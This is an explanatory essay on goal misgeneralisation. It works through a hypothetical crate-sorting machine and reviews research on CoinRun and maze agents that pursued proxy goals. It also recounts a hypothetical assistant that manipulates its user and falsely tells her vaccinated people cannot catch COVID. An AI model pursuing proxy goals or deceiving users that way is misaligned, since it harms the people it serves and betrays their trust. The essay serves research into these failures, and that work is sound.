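# Goal misgeneralisation when a classifier's training leaves out a dimension its designers care about

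## Features, proxies and goals in a trained classifier

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an AI system gets correct feedback throughout training and learns to do well by it, but then competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend in situations the training did not cover. The best-known examples are game-playing agents, but it can also occur in a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort cases into categories. It is a particular danger when the designers care about a property of the cases that had no influence on what the classifier learned.

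At a distribution centre for agricultural produce in South Korea, a robot lifted boxes of bell peppers and placed them on a pallet. While a robotics worker was inspecting its sensors, the arm pushed him down against the conveyor belt and crushed him to death. The robot had apparently identified him as a box, according to AFP's *S. Korean man killed by industrial robot*, which relayed a police account from the Yonhap news agency. The police account mentioned a malfunction, and the cause may have had nothing to do with machine learning, but a learned classifier can make the same mistake without malfunctioning. The designers of such a robot don't want it to accept a person as a box. The person is an *excluded case*, one that the designers would have ruled out if anyone had asked them about it. The question usually doesn't come up, because the belt normally carries only boxes.

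### How training picks a rule

To train a classifier, engineers first collect cases whose right answers they already know. Each case pairs an input, which is a set of measurements, with a label, which is the answer, such as box or no box, or malignant or benign. They then choose a large family of rules for getting from inputs to labels. In a neural network, each setting of the internal numbers is one such rule. A *score function* rates the rules on the training cases. For a classifier, the score can be as simple as the share of cases where the rule's output matches the label. For an agent in a game, it is usually the reward the agent collects. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the internal numbers to raise the score, and the engineers keep the final rule.

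Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe training this way in *Goal Misgeneralization*. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) do the same with the sign reversed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, where the procedure minimises a rule's average error. They also describe the usual final step, in which engineers test the rule on cases held back at random from the same collection. If the rule does well, the engineers expect it to do well on further cases of the same kind. That expectation is reasonable, but it doesn't extend to other kinds of cases. Neither training nor testing checks whether the rule is the one the designers had in mind. Training selected the rule because its outputs matched the labels, and could equally have selected any other rule whose outputs matched.

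Each measured property in the input is a *feature*. A case's feature values, listed in a fixed order, are *coordinates* that place the case as a point in a space with one axis per feature. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* imagines a space with enough axes to describe an object completely. A robin's position in that space gives its mass, 0.07 kilograms, along with its volume, shape, colour, DNA and all other information in the bird.

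A real classifier works in a far smaller space. Suppose the classifier in a pepper-stacking machine receives only an object's length, width and height. No axis represents whether the object is cardboard or alive, so a box and a crouching man with the same three measurements fall on the same point. A rule that takes only these coordinates as input must return the same answer for both, however large the network or long the training run. The classifier's confidence can't distinguish them either, because the classifier computes it from the same coordinates. If ten thousand boxes have landed near that point, it will label the man "box" with the same high confidence it gives a box.

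### Rules that tie

Even when the input includes every relevant feature, several rules may fit the training cases equally well but give different answers on new ones. This is called *underspecification*. Shah and colleagues illustrate it with a toy example small enough to check by hand.

An assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. It describes each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, then searches for three weights that always give the flight Alice chose the highest total. Alice's true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights, so she dislikes all three, especially stops. She once chose a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop daytime flight costing 8. Her own weights give these flights totals of −10, −12 and −13, so the flight she chose scores highest. But the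 weights 1, −5 and 2, which would suit somebody who enjoys paying more and flying at night, give totals of 9, 1 and 3, so the same flight scores highest. Both sets of weights also give the highest total to the flight she chose on the other occasion.

Suppose the assistant must now choose between a daytime non-stop at 4 and a night non-stop at 8. Under Alice's weights, the daytime flight scores higher, at −4 against −11. Under the other weights, the night flight scores higher, at 10 against 4, so an assistant that happened to learn them would book the night flight, which Alice would hate.

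In both past choices, the only non-stop flight on offer flew at night, so flying at night was correlated with something Alice wanted. A *proxy* is a feature that occurs with the intended one in training but may occur without it later. *Distribution shift*, a difference between the mix of cases in training and the mix in use, can break the correlation. For the flight assistant, the first daytime non-stop flight would be enough to break it. Held-back test cases would not have revealed the problem, because they come from the same mix as the training cases.

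When several rules fit the training data equally well, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect training to favour proxies that are easier to learn than the intended objective, either because they rely on simpler features or because they bring reward more often. Chance also affects which rule is learned. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting values. The models did equally well on held-out cases but diverged on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. They found this in every application they examined, from computer vision to health records.

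A classifier can learn a proxy even when following the true goal would score slightly better in training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* for training that stops a little short of the best possible score, as real training does. If situations where the proxy and the true goal call for different behaviour are no more frequent in training than that shortfall, a rule that always follows the proxy can still score well enough to be accepted. For example, if scores run from 0 to 1 and training accepts any score within 0.01 of the best, such situations can make up one in a hundred. The theorem shows that training can produce such a rule, but not how often it does.

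### Three ways for a dimension to go missing

A *missing dimension* is a property that the designers care about but that did not shape what the system learned. A dimension can go missing in three ways, which need different repairs.

An *unmeasured dimension* is a property missing from the system's inputs. For example, a stacker that receives only an object's length, width and height has no input for whether the object is cardboard or a living body.

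An *unvaried dimension* is a feature of the inputs that stayed constant in training or always changed together with another feature. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf picture they chose had snow in it, by design, and the classifier answered "wolf" wherever there was snow.

An *unscored dimension* is one that varied in training but did not affect the label or reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. Correctness was the unscored dimension, since it varied from answer to answer but the feedback tracked something else.

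Leaving a dimension unscored is a *specification error*, because the score function then rates behaviour wrongly by the designers' own standards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this "goal misspecification" and distinguishes it from goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues also separate the two, using "goal misgeneralisation" only for systems where the feedback given was correct. A quick way to tell them apart is to ask how the score function would have rated the bad output.

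Unmeasured and unvaried dimensions are easy to confuse because in both cases the designers find the system relying on a proxy. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that came to rely heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that was not in the photograph. If so, the ink carried some of that information into the image, and a rule that used the ink would score better on the training data than any rule that ignored it. More photographs of the same kind would only strengthen the classifier's reliance on ink. With the wolf classifier, by contrast, a rule based on the animal could in principle have scored just as well as the rule based on snow, and a few training photographs of wolves on grass would have made the animal rule score better.

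D'Amour and colleagues call a failure like the one with the ink "structural" and expect every classifier from the same training process to share it. But when several rules do equally well in training, different runs can learn different rules.

### When a wrong rule counts as a wrong goal

Many systems simply stop working on unfamiliar cases. This is a *capability failure*, which both standard definitions of goal misgeneralisation are meant to exclude. One agent that Shah and colleagues discuss showed both kinds of failure. It was trained with rewards to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, often alongside an expert bot that did so. When the researchers flipped its view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot around every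 obstacle and collected one penalty after another. It could still navigate well, but it used that ability to pursue the goal of following its partner.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as behaviour that earns low reward in the new environment and is better explained by a goal than by a fixed routine. They base this comparison on *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which describes a "device" directly by the outputs it gives for its inputs and an "agent" by the function it optimises.

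The test for goal misgeneralisation compares two probabilities of a record of the system's behaviour. The first, A, is the probability of that record if the system were pursuing some reward function, averaged over candidate reward functions weighted by how likely each seemed beforehand. The second, D, is the probability of the same record if the system were running some fixed policy, averaged over candidate policies in the same way. The system has misgeneralised its goal if reward is low and A exceeds D on average across its behaviour in the new environment. The same calculation ranks candidate goals by how well they fit the system's behaviour. In CoinRun, a platform game whose coin was always at the far end of the level in training, "move right" fits better than "get the coin".

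Shah and colleagues add a condition about what the system *could* do. They count a system as capable of a task in some setting if someone could tune it to do the task well there quickly, compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning includes rewording the instructions to a language model or training it a little more on a small set of examples. Goal misgeneralisation then occurs when, in the new setting, the system is capable of the intended task but, without any tuning, accomplishes some other task instead. They call this account of capability provisional. Their definition excludes a system that pursues the wrong goal and could not have pursued the right one, which the definition of Langosco and colleagues includes.

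Shah and colleagues point out that their flight assistant is capable of picking the most expensive flight, since changing three weights would make it do so. It is not capable of picking the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no feature for that. Similarly, the pepper-stacker has no feature that separates a man from a box, so no amount of quick tuning will make it spare the man, and by the stricter definition its error is a capability failure. An error can count as goal misgeneralisation under both definitions if the classifier measures the missing dimension but training didn't vary it. If the classifier doesn't measure the dimension, the error meets at most the looser definition. The difference should matter to the engineer, because the stacker needs a new sensor, while the wolf classifier needs new photographs.

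*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent definition that fits the looser reading. It requires the system to perform optimally on the training objective during training and, in the new situations, to perform optimally on some other objective while falling far short on the original. It has no condition about tuning. The paper also proves that if two goals require exactly the same behaviour throughout training but sharply different behaviour elsewhere, any training method that does not favour one equally capable system over another may produce the one with the wrong goal.

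None of these definitions requires the system to contain an explicit goal. Orseau and colleagues judge from behaviour alone. Shah and colleagues say that the system needs neither an internal representation of the goal nor a desire to pursue it, as long as its behaviour can be viewed as performing the task well. So saying that the wolf classifier "has the goal of detecting snow" means that its answers are almost the same as a good snow detector's.

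Talk of goals fits classifiers less well than it fits agents. Langosco and colleagues say that capability and goal are difficult to disentangle in supervised learning, which is learning from labelled examples. For an agent that learns from reward, they can roughly associate capability with understanding how the environment works, and the goal with understanding what earns reward. A classifier gives one answer per case and has no obstacles to get around, so there is much less behaviour from which to infer a goal. Shah and colleagues are less cautious and offer several image classifiers as examples that one can interpret as goal misgeneralisation. Saying only that one *can* interpret them this way is probably the right strength of claim. The interpretation is convincing for the wolf classifier, where the unintended task is easy to name and the classifier does it well, but the word "goal" adds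 nothing when a classifier's errors follow no pattern that anybody can describe.

### Features that nobody thought to vary

Designers can often list what their system does not measure, but it is harder to list what never varied during training. Shah and colleagues call these unchanging properties "fixed" features and give a hypothetical example. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, an AI assistant learns to arrange Alice's social life. Alice tends to meet her friends at restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "book whatever Alice prefers" earn the same approval every time. When the pandemic comes, Alice asks for a video call. The assistant has all the information it needs about her new preference, but it tries to persuade her to eat at Thai Noodle instead. When she answers that she would rather not get sick, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch COVID.

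The absence of a pandemic was a fixed feature, and Shah and colleagues stress that every training set has a great many such features. For example, there was no major world war during training, clean water was cheap and fairly plentiful in developed countries, and quantum computers had not replaced ordinary ones. No designer would think to list these conditions, let alone collect training cases in which they were different.

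Some fixed features identify a category only because nobody has yet built an exception. The essay *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace* (2021) describes a hypothetical powerful AI instructed to make humans happy, with "human" defined as a featherless biped with broad flat nails, and "happy" as smiling with raised levels of certain hormones. These definitions currently pick out happy people quite well, but they also fit a tiny toy robot with a painted smile and some hormones around its processor. They work today because no such robots exist, but an AI that can manufacture things could build them.

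Most fixed features must be harmless for any given system. For example, a scheduling assistant is unlikely to misbehave because quantum computers have improved. But when Shah and colleagues wrote, nobody knew what share of fixed features was harmful. They had deliberately built many of their examples to show the failure, so these were poor evidence of how common it is. They asked for studies that would vary fixed features one after another and count how many made a system misbehave.

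## A sorting machine that knows only position

In this fictional example, a machine stands over a yard 10 metres square and crushes old crates more than 5 metres from the entrance. Crates nearer the entrance are for reuse, so it leaves them alone. Each object has two coordinates: x, its distance in metres from the entrance, and y, its distance in metres from the left-hand wall. Engineers trained the machine on 1,000 objects, none of them alive, which they had correctly labelled "crush" or "leave" by hand. A surveyor is now standing at (9, 3).

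The designers' intended rule is "crush anything that is beyond 5 m and not alive", which fits all 1,000 labels. The shorter rule "crush anything beyond 5 m" fits them too, because none of the labelled objects was alive. A million more crates would not distinguish the two rules. The surveyor is the first case where they give different answers. A machine that kept both rules could detect the difference and ask a human, but ordinary training keeps only one.

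The machine's confidence doesn't protect the surveyor either. Suppose it computes the score 2x − 10, crushes when the score is positive, and converts the score into a probability of "crush" with the standard S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The probability is 0.5 at 5 m, 0.73 at 5.5 m, 0.88 at 6 m, and 0.9997 at 9 m, where the surveyor is standing. This makes sense for crates, because a small error in measuring x could put a crate at 5.1 m on the wrong side of the boundary, but not one at 9 m. But the probability depends only on an object's position relative to the boundary between two groups of crates, so the surveyor gets the same probability as a crate beside her.

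A safeguard that pauses the machine whenever the probability is between 0.1 and 0.9 would therefore protect people standing between 3.9 m and 6.1 m from the entrance, but nobody further in. Longer training would narrow that strip. Doubling the score to 4x − 20 keeps the boundary at 5 m but makes the machine more confident about every training crate, which the usual score functions reward. It also raises the probability of "crush" for the surveyor to 0.9999999.

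### No sensor for life

Suppose the machine's only inputs are x and y, so it doesn't measure whether something is alive. Like the pepper-stacker, it must then give the same answer for a crate and a surveyor at (9, 3), so training could never have produced the intended rule.

Engineers might try to fix this by adding living things to the training data. Suppose 1 in every 1,000 objects around (9, 3) is now alive, and the engineers correctly label it "leave". Such classifiers are usually trained to maximise the average logarithm of the probability they give to the correct label. If the machine gives "crush" a probability of p at that spot, its average score there is 0.999 ln p + 0.001 ln(1 − p), which is highest when p = 0.999. So the probability of "crush" only falls to 0.999, and the machine still crushes the surveyor. More data of the same kind would bring p closer to 0.999.

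The decision changes if the engineers score consequences instead of correct labels. Say that crushing a crate gains 1 and crushing a person loses 10,000. The average value of crushing whatever is at (9, 3) is then 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 10,000 = −9.001, while leaving it alone is worth 0. If living things are equally common everywhere beyond 5 m, the best policy for a machine that knows only position is to crush nothing. Training scored by these gains and losses would favour that policy too, even though the machine still couldn't tell a surveyor from a crate.

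A new sensor that recognised every living thing would make the machine worth running again, with an average gain of 0.999 per object. With these invented figures, even a fairly poor sensor would be enough. If it misses a fraction q of living things and never mistakes a crate for one, the average gain is 0.999 − 10q per object, which is positive as long as the sensor misses fewer than about one living thing in ten. The designers would presumably want a much better sensor, which suggests that the assumed loss of 10,000 is too small.

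Position can sometimes partly make up for what the sensors lack. Suppose visitors usually keep to a walkway along the left-hand wall, where y is less than 1. Many of the objects in that strip will be alive, and a classifier flexible enough to treat the strip separately will learn a lower probability of "crush" there. It will spare people on the walkway because of where they are standing. The surveyor has stepped off the walkway to y = 3, so the machine treats her as it would a crate in the same place.

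### A sensor whose reading never changed

If the machine is given a working sensor for life but is trained on the same 1,000 lifeless objects, being alive becomes an unvaried dimension. Let the score be w_x·x + w_m·m + b, where m is the sensor's reading, w_x and w_m are weights, and b is a constant. A weight for y would make no difference here. Before training, w_x, w_m and b are all zero.

Each training step takes a case and subtracts the machine's current probability of "crush" from the correct answer (1 for "crush", 0 for "leave") to get the error. It then multiplies the error by a small number, and adds the result times x to w_x and the result times m to w_m. The constant b behaves like a weight whose input is always 1. Assume that training stops when w_x is 2 and the boundary for crates is at 5 metres.

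How the machine treats the surveyor now depends on how the engineers coded the sensor. If m = 1 means "alive", then m was 0 for every training object. Every update to w_m was an error multiplied by 0, so w_m stayed at 0. The sensor correctly reads 1 for the surveyor, but the machine multiplies that reading by 0 and gives her the same score as a crate.

If m = 1 means "inanimate", then m was 1 for every training object, just like the constant input for b. Since w_m and b started equal and received identical updates, they stayed equal. They must add up to −10 to put the crate boundary at 5 m, so each is −5. For a living thing, m is 0 and the score is 2x − 5, which is positive beyond 2.5 m. The machine will therefore crush a person at 3 m, with a probability of 0.73, although it would leave a crate at the same spot. Nobody designed this difference. It arises because training put half of the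 −10 that keeps the machine from crushing nearby crates into w_m, which adds nothing to the score of a living thing.

Other codes give other results:

| Code for inanimate | Code for alive | w_m | b | Boundary for a living thing | Surveyor at 9 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −10 | 5 m | crushed |
| 1 | 0 | −5 | −5 | 2.5 m | crushed |
| −1 | 1 | 5 | −5 | 0 m | crushed |
| 1 | 3 | −5 | −5 | 10 m | spared |

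The last row could arise if the sensor reports category numbers, such as 1 for a crate, 2 for a vehicle and 3 for a person, and the engineers feed those numbers straight into the score. The machine then leaves the surveyor alone, but only because of how someone numbered the categories. All four machines treat any given crate the same way, so testing them on held-back crates would not distinguish them.

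The starting values also matter, because neural networks usually start from small random numbers instead of zeros. With m = 1 for "alive", w_m would then keep its random starting value, so the boundary for a living thing would be slightly nearer or further than 5 m, depending on the random seed.

Training on living things can help here because the machine has a weight, w_m, that can respond to them, but the result depends on where they stood. Suppose m = 1 means "alive", the score for crates is still 2x − 10, and all the living examples stood at 6 m, where a crate scores 2. Any w_m below −2 classifies those examples correctly. But with w_m at −3, the surveyor at 9 m scores 18 − 10 − 3 = 5, and the machine crushes her with a probability of 0.993. To spare a person anywhere in the yard, w_m must be below −10, because a crate at the far end scores 10. The engineers therefore need either examples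 of people at the far end or a different kind of rule, in which being alive overrides distance instead of adding a term to the score.

The flight-booking assistant that Shah and colleagues describe has the same weakness, although all its features varied in training. Its weights are c for cost, s for stops and n for night flights. In the first of the two choices it learned from, Alice took a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop daytime flight costing 8. To reproduce that choice, the weights must satisfy 7c + n > 4c + s + n and 7c + n > 8c + s, which simplify to s < 3c and s < n − c. Whatever c and n are, a low enough s satisfies both, so a strong enough dislike of stops is enough to explain the choice. For example, an assistant with c = 0, s = −1 and n = 0 would make the same choice while ignoring cost and time of day.

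When the assistant later chooses between a daytime non-stop at 4 and a night non-stop at 8, neither flight has a stop, so s drops out and the daytime flight wins only if 4c + n is negative. Alice's weights of −1, −5 and −3 make it −7, while the learned weights of 1, −5 and 2 make it 6. Both sets of weights fit both of Alice's choices, so those choices don't determine the sign. A single example of Alice choosing between two non-stop flights could rule out the wrong weights. But no example could teach the assistant to count daytime legs, because it has no feature for them, just as no example could teach the sorter without a sensor to recognise life.

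### Whether the sorter has a wrong goal

Under Shah and colleagues' stricter definition, the position-only sorter's error is a capability failure, because no tuning would let it crush the crates beyond 5 m and spare the people there. Changing w_m alone would let the sorter with an ignored sensor do both, so its error can count as goal misgeneralisation.

But this verdict depends on how the designers describe the task. If the intended task is "never crush a person", even the sorter without the sensor is capable of it, because lowering b to −1,000 makes it leave everything alone. The designers should also prefer this setting when 1 object in 1,000 is alive. An engineer who calls the death a capability failure is assuming that the machine had to keep running.

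The looser definition, from Langosco and colleagues, depends on whether a goal explains the behaviour better than a fixed policy does. They tested this in a small grid whose squares were the possible goals. One policy always walked to the square where the goal had been in training, even after the goal had moved, and the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. For another policy, which had memorised one route and moved at random when it started anywhere else, the probability was 0.07.

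The test works well in the grid because naming one target square predicts a sensible move from every other square, whereas a fixed policy has to list the moves separately. For the sorter, "it acts so as to crush whatever is beyond 5 m" is about as long as "it outputs 'crush' when x is more than 5", and both predict the same answers. The goal is the better explanation if the candidate fixed policies are arbitrary lists with a separate answer for every spot in the yard, but the two explanations tie if the candidates include simple thresholds. So the sorter can meet the definition, but whether it does depends on which policies somebody considered likely beforehand. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define.

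The choice of code affects this question too, even when the data, labels and training procedure are the same. When m = 1 means "alive", "crush whatever is beyond 5 m" is a complete description of the sorter's behaviour and sounds like a goal. When m = 1 means "inanimate", the description becomes "crush crates beyond 5 m and living things beyond 2.5 m". Hardly anyone would call that a goal; it reads like a formula with a misplaced number.

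Another approach looks at how a system chooses its outputs. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* suggests that a system is usually goal-directed if it searches over possible actions and picks the one that does best on some measure of goodness. The essay allows exceptions, such as a system that picks actions beginning with the letter A. It also doesn't consider search necessary, since many people are goal-directed without having a goal built into their brains that they use to choose actions. The sorter multiplies once and adds once, or does each twice with the sensor, and then checks the sign. One could describe this as a search over two actions, but then nearly every classifier would be goal-directed and the term would no longer distinguish anything.

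Some critics object to the word "misgeneralisation". *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, a forum essay, contrasts two imaginary AIs that both make people happy during training. One pursues a concept of happiness that matches the human one in ordinary cases but, once the AI is powerful, is best satisfied by locking people in cells and drugging them. The other has a mixture of goals, none of them happiness, that happen to produce kind behaviour until circumstances change. The essay argues that "misgeneralisation" is misleading for both, but especially for the second. Similarly, when primates became clever enough to invent condoms, they weren't misapplying a concept of genetic fitness, because they barely had such a concept and weren't pursuing it.

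Steven Byrnes replied that the essay was treating generalisation as a mental act, something an agent does with a concept. He uses the word for whatever a system does in other situations after receiving feedback in some, and "mis" for the programmer's view that the result is wrong. Another commenter found this unhelpful, because "misgeneralisation" still suggests that there is a natural, correct way to generalise. He proposed "malgeneralisation" for an outcome the programmer merely dislikes, but worried that people would read it as "malicious generalisation". Byrnes compared his own usage to a programmer saying that her software "did the wrong thing", meaning that it didn't do what she intended.

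His reading suits the sorter. The 1,000 labels contain nothing about living things, so the rule "crush whatever is beyond 5 m" fits them as well as the same rule with "and not alive" added. The first rule is wrong only by the designers' standard. That is enough to call the outcome an error, but not to conclude that the machine reasoned badly about what they meant.

The essay's first AI, which has the wrong concept of happiness, still matters because it affects which remedies people try. The essay argues that an AI can understand what humans mean by "happiness" and still pursue something else, although some people expect the problem to disappear once AIs are clever enough to have that understanding. The sorter has a simple version of this problem. When m = 1 means "alive", the machine receives a perfectly accurate reading that the surveyor is alive but multiplies it by zero, so a better sensor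 wouldn't save her.

Another reply to the essay defends the term by distinguishing a system's "behavioral goal", which an observer can ascribe to the system to predict what it does, from any goal inside it. The commenter compares the CoinRun agent with the classifier that detected snow instead of huskies, and calls the classifier's error "concept misgeneralization". That term also describes the sorter more naturally. Its category "things to crush" matched the designers' category on 1,000 objects, but it also includes the next object, which theirs excludes.

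Many systems use a classifier to decide what to do, so the distinction between a classifier's "concept" and an agent's "goal" depends mostly on where one draws the system's boundary. If the sorter only printed "crush" on a screen, it would have a bad concept, but with a hydraulic press attached, the same score gets the surveyor killed. The repair is the same in both cases, so an engineer can mostly ignore the choice of word. The word "goal" would be useful for predicting how a system will overcome obstacles, but the sorter never faces any.

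*More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a forum post that part of the group behind the paper by Shah and colleagues published alongside it, argues that the failure can occur in any learning system, not only in those that learn from reward. One commenter objected that the paper's examples looked like capability failures. In one of them, he said, the environment suddenly changes and the system has no means of adapting, "so of course it fails". He also found it awkward to say that language models have goals.

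The first of these complaints seems right about the sorter without a sensor. It is weaker against the sorter with a sensor, which has the information it needs and follows its wrong rule without error. The post also describes a case where the group held back from applying the label. They had guessed that a language model trained to summarise news might learn that stating real-world facts is important, and might therefore invent facts when summarising essays that had none. As they recalled, the model did sometimes make things up, but its behaviour was odd in so many ways that they couldn't attribute a simple goal to it, and they left the example out of the paper.

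In the discussion of the misnomer essay, a commenter who presented the formal definition from Langosco and colleagues as "our definition" said it was flawed in many ways, though he knew of none with smaller flaws. One of his complaints was that it is "sketchy" to extend a reward function beyond the situations used in training. This is a practical problem for the sorter, because the claim that its feedback was correct assumes that the engineers would have labelled the surveyor "leave". They would have, since they labelled by hand. But if a device had measured x and printed "crush" for everything beyond 5 m, the same 1,000 labels would have come from a faulty score function, and a specification error would have caused the surveyor's death.

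### Environments that leave two goals tied

Friedl and colleagues prove a general lemma about tied goals that covers the sorter. They describe a training environment as a set of variables with causal links between them, plus a utility function U that gives the score. An "agent" in their framework is anything that supplies a policy for each possible shift in the environment. One of their examples is a system that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. If a fully capable agent learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed at zero, it stops relying on that gauge. They add that the results also apply to systems that aren't agents in the usual sense.

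An environment is *ambiguous* between U and another utility function, V, if exactly the same policies are best for both in every training situation. V *substantially diverges* from U if there is some situation where every policy that is best for V does very badly by U. For the sorter, let U be the designers' values, which score +1 for each crate crushed beyond 5 m and −10,000 for each person crushed there. Let V score +1 for crushing anything beyond 5 m. Both score −1 for crushing anything nearer. With no living things in training, U and V always give the same score, so the same policies are best for both. Once 1 object in 1,000 beyond 5 m is a person, the best policy for V still crushes everything there and scores an average of −9.001 per object under U, while stopping would score 0.

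To prove the lemma, suppose the training method may output any system that performs optimally in training, and take a system that is optimal for V in every situation. Because of the ambiguity, this system is also optimal for U throughout training, so the method may output it. In the situation where the two utilities diverge, it is still optimal for V but performs very badly under U. This is what Friedl and colleagues define as goal misgeneralisation.

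The result covers classifiers whose training labels are always right. Friedl and colleagues describe a system that labels code correct or incorrect, trained on a human engineer's judgements. If the engineer made no mistakes on the training code, "is this code correct?" and "would the engineer call it correct?" have the same answers throughout training. The answers differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

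Their definition also classifies the sorter differently from the other two. Even the machine without a sensor misgeneralises when 1 object in 1,000 is alive, because it could have done better by stopping. But if only 1 in 100,000 is alive, crushing is worth 0.99999 − 0.1 = 0.89999 per object, so it is also the best policy for U available to a machine that knows only position. Even when the machine crushes a surveyor, it is following the best policy it can under the designers' stated values. By this definition its goal is not wrong, and the only possible faults are the missing sensor and the figure of 10,000.

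The lemma shows that training *may* produce the wrong system, but gives no probability. It also assumes that the training method is indifferent between equally capable systems, whereas real methods are usually more likely to produce some systems than others. With zero starting weights and m = 1 for "alive", the sorter's training isn't indifferent, because w_m stays at 0 every time and the machine always ignores life. Friedl and colleagues allow for this by calling a method indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it could output either. The sorter's developers can work out which system its training favours from a few lines of algebra on the update rule, but nobody can do this for a network with billions of weights, so its developers usually have to assume that training could produce either system.

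## Game agents that learned a place instead of an object

When a network is too large to analyse with algebra, researchers can train it and then change something that stayed fixed during training. Langosco and colleagues did this with small arcade games, and describe the results as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. The games come from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically. Each agent was a neural network that received the pixels on the screen and chose a move. It usually trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. That much variety kept the agents from simply memorising routes, and they became good at getting around levels they had never seen, but the training levels all had one feature in common.

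### A coin that never moved

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, which is the only reward, and ends the level. Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the far right of every training level, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

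The agent learned to go right instead of going to the coin, even though the coin was visible and the reward for it was correct. The reward only measures how well a series of moves turned out, and nothing in the training signal identifies the coin as the reason for the points. Training makes the moves that led to 10 points more likely in similar situations, and in this game those moves mostly took the agent to the right. An agent that looked for the coin and an agent that just kept going right would have scored the same on every training level. Going right also appears to be easier to learn, because the direction is the same on every screen, whereas going to the coin requires the network to recognise a small object and find a way to it.

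The coin's position was an unvaried dimension, because it always changed together with the position of the end wall.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. To find out how often, Langosco and colleagues measured how many coins an agent would collect if the coins were invisible. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed visible coins less often than invisible ones. The coin therefore had some influence on them, so "it learned to go right" is a good but incomplete summary of their behaviour.

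The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. Randomising just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and randomising more reduced it further. It is surprising that such a small share had this effect, because an agent that always ran to the end would lose at most 10 points on one level in fifty, or 0.2 points per level on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a proxy can survive training if the situations that expose it are rare enough, but 2% was apparently not rare enough for this one to survive reliably.

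Shah and colleagues also tried more varied training on CoinRun and found that it prevented the failure, but the researchers already knew which feature to vary.

### The wall at the end of the level

The agent could have learned to go right or to go to the tall wall that always stood beside the coin, since both goals fit its behaviour in training. Langosco and colleagues tested this and found that two parts of the same agent had learned different proxies.

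The agent's actor chooses its moves, and its critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to evaluate the actor's moves. The researchers compared these estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers mapped which pixels most affected the estimates, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

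They then made the end wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the actor had been heading for whatever the critic rated most highly, it would have stopped there or come back.

The actor had therefore learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. The training levels couldn't separate these proxies because the coin always ended the level before the agent could go further. A developer who looked only at the critic would have wrongly predicted where the agent would go. Langosco and colleagues warn that a mismatch like this could cause goal misgeneralisation even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation.

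Unlike the crate sorter, this agent meets different obstacles on every level, so calling "go right" its goal does help to predict its moves.

### Proxies that were only roughly right

In CoinRun, the proxy matched the intended goal perfectly throughout training. The researchers used a maze game, in which a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese, to test whether agents would still learn a proxy that sometimes failed during training. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each run. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised the researchers.

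A possible explanation is that going to the corner remained useful. If the cheese was a few squares from the corner, an agent that went there first would have only a short search left. It took longer on most levels but seldom ended up at the wrong end of the maze. In CoinRun, by contrast, a randomised coin could be anywhere along the route, so an agent that ran past it might get nothing.

A game with keys and chests shows how an agent can learn to pursue a means to a goal instead of the goal. The agent collects keys in a maze, and each key opens one chest. Only opening chests earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. With three keys and six chests, for example, the agent can open only three chests, so each key it collects lets it earn another reward. An agent that collects keys whenever it can, and opens chests when it comes across them, will do well in training.

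The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. With six keys and three chests, the last three keys are worthless. But the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. The game displays the keys an agent has collected in the top right corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those too.

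Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned this proxy because it succeeded at the proxy more often than it was rewarded for chests. They compare this with evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. They also cite Singh and colleagues, who observed that agents with limited experience often earn more of the true reward when trained on a proxy for it. If so, a proxy learned in training may solve the training problem well and cause trouble only when circumstances change.

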